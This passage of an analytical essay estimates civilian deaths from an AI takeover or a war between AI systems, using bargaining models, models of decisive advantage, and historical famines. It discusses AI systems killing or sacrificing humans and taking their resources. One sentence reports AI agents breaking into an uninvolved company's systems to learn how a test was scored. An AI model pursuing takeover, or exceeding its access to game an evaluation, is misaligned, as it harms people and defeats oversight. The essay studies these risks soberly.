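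The writer John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects either very few deaths or near-extinction. He gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance that it leaves nobody alive or only a tiny, powerless remnant. These figures include futures without a takeover, but if there is one, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. This is consistent with his other figures if every takeover falls into one of the two deadlier groups and those in the middle group kill half of humanity, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89.

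Levin argues that people would not stand by while industry made the Earth unlivable. They would fight, and the AI system would either lose or exterminate them. He also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths soar. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because a war is not a single impact, and past total wars killed intermediate shares of the population. His point about resistance is stronger. If people fought back, they would no longer be bystanders, and some who might have starved would die by violence instead. But Levin is writing about a war between AI and humanity, and two AI systems at war with each other might be too occupied to hunt down everyone who resisted.

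### Whether AI systems would bargain instead

Some writers doubt that very capable systems would go to war at all, because war destroys things that both sides want. The standard version of this argument is the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses the model to explain why AI and humanity might fight anyway. He does not consider wars between AI systems, though some of his reasons also apply to them.

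Two sides, A and B, are in dispute over a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of the pot:

A's expected gain from war = p × (1 − d)

B's expected gain from war = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If A has a 30 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, A expects to get 24 percent of the pot from fighting and B expects 56 percent. Any deal that gives A between 24 and 44 percent is better for both than war. The width of that range, 20 percentage points, equals the share that war would destroy.

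The share destroyed by war includes only what the belligerents value. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict that is costly to people may not be costly to the AI systems fighting it. If neither side values human lives, human deaths do not make peace more attractive to them.

One of Goldstein's three main reasons why bargaining could fail is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If both think they have a 70 percent chance, each wants at least 56 percent of what is at stake, and their demands add up to 112 percent. AI capabilities are hard to measure, test scores do not translate into chances of victory, and nobody has seen such a war before. Each side also has a reason to bluff.

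A shifting balance of power can also lead to war. Suppose a side has an even chance of winning today but expects only a 20 percent chance after its rival's next upgrade. Fighting is worth 0.40 to it now and only 0.16 later. The rival could promise a generous peace but would have little reason to keep its promise once it was stronger. Goldstein thinks this danger is especially great with AI because its abilities may improve suddenly. Some deals would themselves shift the balance, such as one over whether an AI system may improve itself. Two AI systems dividing up data centres would face the same problem, since the side that got more would grow stronger.

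Goldstein's remaining reason concerns how far a war escalates once it starts. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it expects the other to do the same. Humans at war have often coordinated on limits that both sides could recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians, in which case humans could not offer to spare AI civilians in exchange for their own safety. AI data centres may also be in cities, where attacking them would kill many people.

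If Christiano is right that a few days' lead could decide a war, restraint is even harder to sustain than in Goldstein's example. Suppose a side that breaks the limits alone gets 0.5 instead of 0.3. Then each side does better by breaking them whatever the other does, so both break them and get 0.1.

Two AI systems might understand each other better than either would understand humans, and might find it easier to agree on limits. But those limits would naturally protect what both sides own. People would belong to neither side, so neither would have that reason to spare them. An agreement to slow down industry could still save people, even if the systems made it for other reasons.

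Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses war between AI systems directly and suggests that they might settle disputes in ways that states cannot. They could let each other inspect copies of themselves until each understood which promises the other would keep. They could also perform a "value handshake", in which they jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But early systems might be able to start a war before they could do either, or might fall behind if they took the time. They might also lock in demands before knowing what the other side had committed to.

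*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is the newest model of this last problem. In it, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, can bind themselves in advance to rules for bargaining over a resource. Alice might bind herself to demand everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. If she commits to demanding 50 percent and Bob commits to demanding 70 percent, the talks fail and they may fight. An agent might refuse to learn about the other's commitments so that the other gains nothing by committing first, but both could try this at once.

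DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information about its strength or willingness to fight. These assumptions rule out two familiar causes of war, yet commitments can still lead to it. This is a good reply to the claim that sufficiently capable systems would never fight, but it does not show how often they would, because the model gives no probability that their demands would clash.

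### How long and how even the war would be

Soares replied to Christiano that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected they disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI system to gain a decisive advantage. If one system can soon overpower all the others, any war will be short.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled when that would happen, in a draft paper on how many superintelligent systems to expect. The leading system needs some time to prepare an attack, and the system behind it needs some time to prepare a defence. The leader wins outright if

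attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. Suppose that an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the second system is 60 days behind, its defence is ready on day 70, long after the attack. If it is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25, and both systems survive.

In the paper's example, someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take only days, puts the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. That figure comes from assumed probabilities, so it is not evidence for Soares's view. The model leaves out bargaining and allows only one round of attack and defence, so it can show when both sides would survive the opening attack but not how long they would then fight.

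Christiano's argument holds only if the contest is fairly even. A system with a lead of several months could spare people because a few days' delay would not threaten its victory. If the sides are closely matched and defence is easier than attack, neither can finish the war, and both may keep taking land and energy from people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this "long-term ineffectual warfare" and warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of it. They still tentatively think that people would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. If one system in ten shares human values, a single winner has a 90 percent chance of not sharing them, whereas a large group would almost certainly include some that do.

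Even if a war between two AI systems were short, people could be harmed before it began. Systems that expected to fight might ruin farmland or take over power supplies while building up their forces. Soares's reply therefore weakens the argument that the war would be long, but not the argument that a destructive arms race could come before it.

### Whether the systems would care about people

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI system would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected it to satisfy that preference with a substitute, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might change it to suit their own tastes. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent. If the rest of Greenblatt's calculation is right, this slight concern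 would save people from industrial expansion in only about 8 to 12 percent of takeovers, instead of about 70 percent.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an uninvolved company, apparently to learn how a security test was scored, according to the evaluator METR. Nobody died and it was not a war between AI systems, so it is only a small example of AI agents harming an outsider while pursuing another aim.

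In a close war, slight concern for people might not save them, so it matters how likely the systems are to care a great deal. Greenblatt gives a 30 percent chance that they would have a large motive to keep people alive, meaning they would give up more than a thousandth of their resources to do it. In the invented war above, one side lost 5 percent of everything at stake by showing restraint, which is fifty times that threshold.

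## Which causes of civilian death would carry over to a war between AI systems

History offers an argument that people would die in a war between AI systems, separate from Christiano's reasoning about what restraint would cost each side:

1. In past wars, people whom nobody was trying to kill died because belligerents took or broke what they lived on.
2. AI systems at war would fight over electricity, land, industry and transport, and people live on these too.
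3. So people would die in such a war even if neither side aimed at them.

Past famines support the first premise, but taking things from people does not always kill them. Armies lived off England in the 1640s without causing a demographic disaster, and Bengal might have coped with the loss of Burmese rice if other rice had replaced it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people could not replace their losses in time and that nobody else would do it for them.

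The second premise concerns systems that don't yet exist, so the evidence for it comes from what they would need. In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that AI systems running on hardware like today's without human help would need power stations, data centers, and robots to repair both. To multiply, they would also need mines for very pure quartz and factories to turn it into chips. Holden Karnofsky writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems in conflict with humanity would want a headquarters, meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. AI systems in conflict with each other would presumably want the same.

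People depend on only some of these things. A fight over the power station that runs a town's water pumps would hurt the town, but a fight over a distant quartz mine need not. So the second premise is strongest if the systems share their supplies with people. Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AI systems could fit into a relatively small space, possibly underground. Two systems in remote places with their own power plants might fight for some time without cutting off anybody's water.

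The table compares the main causes of civilian death in past wars with their possible counterparts.

| Cause in past wars | Possible counterpart | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Armies eat civilians' food | None, since machines do not eat | No |
| Armies take horses, boats and fertiliser | AI systems take electricity, fuel, vehicles and land | Yes, if they share supplies with people |
| Bombs cut off power and water | Attacks on power stations, data centres or software | Yes |
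| A blockade starves the enemy's people | Pressure on people who work for a rival system | Only while a system needs those people |
| Ships and trains stop carrying food | AI systems seize transport or make it unsafe | Yes |
| Refugees crowd together and fall ill | People flee cities without power or water | Yes |
| Soldiers spread plague and typhus | Disease as a weapon | Only if a system uses it deliberately |

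### Taking and breaking what people live on

Armies have starved people by taking things needed to produce or transport food, such as farm horses in Germany and boats in Bengal. An AI system could likewise take the fuel, trucks and electricity that farms need, or destroy them to keep its rival from using them.

Many farms today depend on machines far more than German farms did in 1914. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent if people gave up all their machines and farmed like medieval peasants. That drop is probably too large for yield per acre, since Bengal fed more than 60 million people in ordinary years almost without tractors. But Bengal had millions of people who knew how to farm that way, and the ploughs and bullocks to do it. A country where few people work on farms could not return to such methods in one season.

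An AI system's demand for resources might also be harder to satisfy than an army's. Soldiers can eat only so much, but an AI system could use more electricity and chips to run more copies of itself. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. In a close war, each side would have a reason to use any spare electricity and chips for itself.

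The closest precedent for broken infrastructure is Iraq in 1991, when the loss of electricity stopped the pumps and sewage plants. *The Perfect Enemy*, an assessment of that war, argues that the coalition overestimated Iraq's abilities and so carried out a huge amount of bombing with almost no military need, including the attacks on the electricity supply. AI systems could make the same mistake, because each would have trouble measuring the other's strength.

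But the coalition lost nothing by destroying power stations it did not use. Two AI systems that relied on the same grid would each have a reason to capture the power stations intact. People might still go without electricity if the victor kept it all, but the victor could restore their supply quickly if it chose to.

AI systems could also stop essential services without damaging a single building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that essential infrastructure may become so entangled with AI that nobody can switch the AI off without cutting off people's livelihoods, and that people may lose the skills to take over. Iraqi engineers in 1991 lacked electricity and spare parts, but they still knew how their pumps worked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that if many institutions rely on the same models, they may all fail together. An attack on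 one widely used model might then disrupt water plants, hospitals and food deliveries in several countries on the same day. The harm would depend on whether operators keep people who can run the equipment by hand.

### Blockade, flight and disease

Britain blockaded Germany partly because hungry civilians might force their government to make peace, and this was one of the main motives for deliberate famine in the world wars. Hunger among people who do not work for an AI system would put no such pressure on it, so its enemy would have little reason to starve them. Food might still not get through, because a belligerent might claim ships for its own cargo or attack any ship that could be carrying chips or machine parts. The British cabinet put its own cargo first when it refused to divert ships to Bengal.

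In a war between AI systems, people would flee a city that had no water or whose data centres were under attack. The crowded refugees in Strasbourg and Ulm show how deadly flight can be. But migration is also a standard way to survive a famine, as Ó Gráda notes in the VoxEU column, and it still helped people in Henan and Greece despite wartime restrictions. Whether flight kills more people than it saves depends largely on whether refugees find food and clean water where they arrive. They would be much less likely to find them if the war had damaged power and transport everywhere.

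Disease caused most of the deaths in the Thirty Years' War, and it is the cause least likely to carry over to a war between AI systems, which would have no soldiers to spread plague. Refugees could still carry infections, but they would not cross a continent every year as armies did. The Thirty Years' War is therefore a poor guide to how many people would die, though it is a good example of armies killing people without meaning to.

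Other diseases can spread without an army. *Measuring the True Costs of War* names dysentery and measles as examples of the preventable diseases that cause most deaths in recent wars. Dysentery spreads when people lose clean water, and measles spreads when vaccination stops. A war between AI systems could interrupt both water supplies and vaccination.

An AI system might also use disease as a weapon. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could plausibly do so, if the AI also found a way to reach communities that isolated themselves. Infecting people would not damage a rival's machines, so it would help a belligerent only if those people worked for the rival or were a threat themselves. Such deaths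 would be deliberate, so they would not support the claim that people would die as a by-product of the war.

### Whether either side would need people alive

In past wars, being useful gave people some protection, as it did for Calcutta's factory workers. AI systems that could do every kind of work would not have this reason to feed anyone. Cotra uses "supremacy" for the point at which people only get in the way and their help is no longer worth the trouble or the cost of their food.

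People might lose their means of buying food even before then. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers an economy in which AI can do all human work. If AI systems multiply faster than factories and equipment, wages could fall until they barely cover the cost of running an AI system, which may be less than a person needs to survive. Better technology could keep wages up for a while by making workers more productive, but this would become harder as progress slowed. In Sen's terms, people would lose their entitlement to food even though the harvest had not shrunk. People with savings, property or government support could still eat if someone was still able to enforce their claims despite the war.

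AI systems depend heavily on people today, and a war that came soon would affect the people who keep them running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems will be self-sufficient, meaning that they could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if everybody died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

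Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that companies will automate chip production because it is profitable. Lee replies that robots still have poor hands and break down too often. He once expected one company's sidewalk delivery robots to spread everywhere soon, but six years later they had not. He also doubts that AI systems would know everything they needed to make chips, because much of the skill is not in any textbook. He thinks that if all the chip industry's workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

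Cotra mentions that manufacturers may already produce about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year from that level, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Her ten-year timeline is therefore long enough only if about 10 million robots were enough, production grew faster, or AI systems found an alternative to humanoid robots. Cotra suggests some alternatives, such as tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee's examples are good evidence of how slowly people deploy robots, but weaker evidence of how fast much more capable AI systems would deploy them.

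An AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself. This gives it a strong reason to avoid human extinction, but only a weak one to keep most people alive. Cotra suggests that an AI civilisation might need only thousands of people for odd physical jobs, while Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, and perhaps more. Fifty million people would be about 0.6 percent of the world's 8.2 billion, and even 500 million would be only about 6 percent.

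Protection would extend beyond the workers themselves, because workers need food, medicine and some reason to cooperate. Lee also points out that the work is spread around the world. If a machine at a mine in Chile needs a person to fix it, that person has to be in Chile. An AI system that relied on such people would have to keep food and transport working in many places. However, protecting Calcutta's workers did not help the rest of Bengal.

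Workers could also become targets. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. If two such systems then went to war, each could weaken the other by killing its engineers or cutting off their food, so deliberate blockade would make military sense again. Greenblatt mentions in the Redwood Research notes that killing fewer people might help AI systems keep human allies during a transition. In a war, that would give each side a reason to protect its own human allies, but not its enemy's.

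The other protection was outside help, such as Sweden's food shipments to Greece. A war between AI systems could leave some countries with food to give, especially if it stayed in one region. If the systems fought over the world's electricity and shipping, there might be none, as in the nuclear famine simulations. Even a country with extra grain would need both sides to let its ships through, and it might have nothing to offer them in return.

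### Whether a short war would kill fewer people

If Soares is right that any war would be short, there would be less time for hunger, but many people could still die after it ended. The 1991 war in Iraq lasted about six weeks. Daponte estimated that roughly 111,000 Iraqis died from its effects on health, most of them after the bombing stopped. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* found that the adult death rate around the time of the war was well above the highest rates during the city bombing campaigns of the much longer Iran–Iraq war.

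A war between AI systems could be much shorter than six weeks. The death toll would then depend mainly on how soon the damage was repaired, because a town can survive a day without pumps, but a month without them may cause an epidemic. The winner would no longer need to hurry, and by Christiano's reasoning it could spare people while giving up almost nothing. It might restore the power, or at least let people restore it themselves. If the winner didn't care about people, it might keep the electricity for itself, and the length of the war would then make little difference to the death toll.

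Greenblatt notes that an AI system with a slight motive to keep people alive might still destroy the natural environment and keep people in a shelter, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. But nobody has built shelters for billions of people, and a system at war would have little time to build them. People who lost their farms and water during the fighting could die before the winner sheltered them.

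A war between AI systems would be most dangerous to people if it began after the systems had stopped needing them, if the sides were so evenly matched that restraint could mean defeat, and if it damaged supplies on every continent. A war between systems that still needed millions of workers could be much less deadly, though those workers might be in greater danger than everyone else.

### Why the ratio of indirect to direct deaths cannot be transferred

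Multiplying a guess at the number of direct deaths by a ratio from a past war gives an estimate of the toll that depends almost entirely on which war is chosen.

| Ratio | Source of the ratio | Indirect deaths if 10 million die directly | If 100,000 die directly | If nobody dies directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Gaza survey, to January 2025 | 1.1 million | 11,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Geneva Declaration's average | 40 million | 400,000 | 0 |
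| 15 | Roughly the top of the Declaration's range | 150 million | 1.5 million | 0 |

In each of the first two columns of deaths, the largest estimate is more than 130 times the smallest, and nothing in the surveys shows which ratio would apply to a war between AI systems.

The last column shows a worse problem. Suppose two AI systems fight with software and drones, kill nobody directly, and leave a continent without electricity for a year. Multiplying zero direct deaths by any ratio gives an estimate of zero indirect deaths, however many people die of hunger and disease. If a falling drone kills one person and a million die of hunger, the ratio is a million to one, which reflects how few people the weapons killed much more than how severe the famine was.

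The 1991 war in Iraq shows how much the ratio of indirect to direct deaths depends on who does the fighting. *The Wages of War* (Conetta 2003) accepts an estimate of 3,664 Iraqi civilians killed in the war and puts the number of soldiers killed at 20,000 to 26,000. Excluding deaths in the uprisings that followed, Daponte's estimate of 111,000 deaths from the war's effects on health is about four times the number of direct deaths. With Daponte's own estimate of 49,000 to 63,000 military deaths, the ratio is about two. If machines had done all of Iraq's fighting and no soldiers had died, the ratio would have risen to about 30, although fewer people would have died in total.

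### Shares of a population

The share of a population that died is a better measure because it does not depend on how many fighters were human. It also allows comparison of famines in populations of different sizes. The next table applies shares from earlier cases to a world population of 8.2 billion. The Iraqi share is based on a population of about 18 million, as implied by the Geneva Declaration's death rate. The worldwide share for the Second World War is Ó Gráda's 20 to 21 million famine deaths divided by the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1940.

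| Case | Share who died | Same share of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991, effects on health | 0.6% | About 50 million |
| Whole world, Second World War, famine | 0.9% | About 75 million |
| Austria, 1944–45, hunger | 1.5% | About 120 million |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | 3% | About 250 million |
| Greece, 1941–44 | 5% | About 410 million |
| Leningrad, 1941–44 | A quarter to a third | 2.1 to 2.7 billion |

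These numbers illustrate scale and are not forecasts. The table includes Bengal and Greece because they had terrible famines. Britain and Japan fought in the same war and avoided famine at home, so applying the Greek share to everyone assumes that the whole world would fare as badly as one of the war's worst-hit countries. The worldwide share from the Second World War avoids this selection bias, but it still assumes that a future war would leave as much of the world's food supply intact as that war did.

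A worldwide breakdown could be deadlier than any of the local famines. Greece eventually received Canadian wheat, and Bengal recovered with a very large harvest while farms elsewhere kept working. If electricity and transport failed on every continent at once, neither kind of recovery would be likely. But most of the world is richer than Bengal was in 1943, and a fight between AI systems might not affect food supplies at all. The share of people who died in any one country would also depend on its farms, its water supply and how long repairs took.

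Estimates of the share of deaths from each cause depend on a normal death rate, as other excess-death estimates do, and an economy already transformed by AI might have a very different normal rate from today's. If AI-designed medicine had halved the death rate before the war, for instance, a return to today's rate would itself mean many excess deaths. Researchers would have to decide whether to attribute those deaths to the war when people had only recently gained the benefits they lost.

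Even the largest share in the table is far from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither a regional war nor an unprecedented global disaster automatically kills everyone, because people live in many places and some can adapt. An argument that humans would go extinct has to explain why none of them would survive. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

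Vermeer also says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is a serious objection to inferring extinction from wartime famine, but it does not fully answer Christiano. The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and in its deadliest climate scenario an AI secretly arranges the production of very potent greenhouse gases. Christiano worries about AI systems that expand industry so fast that they wreck the human habitat without trying to. Cotra also expects that a self-sufficient AI population might have to adapt to heat and pollution from its own factories. No war of the past four centuries involved industrial growth on that scale.
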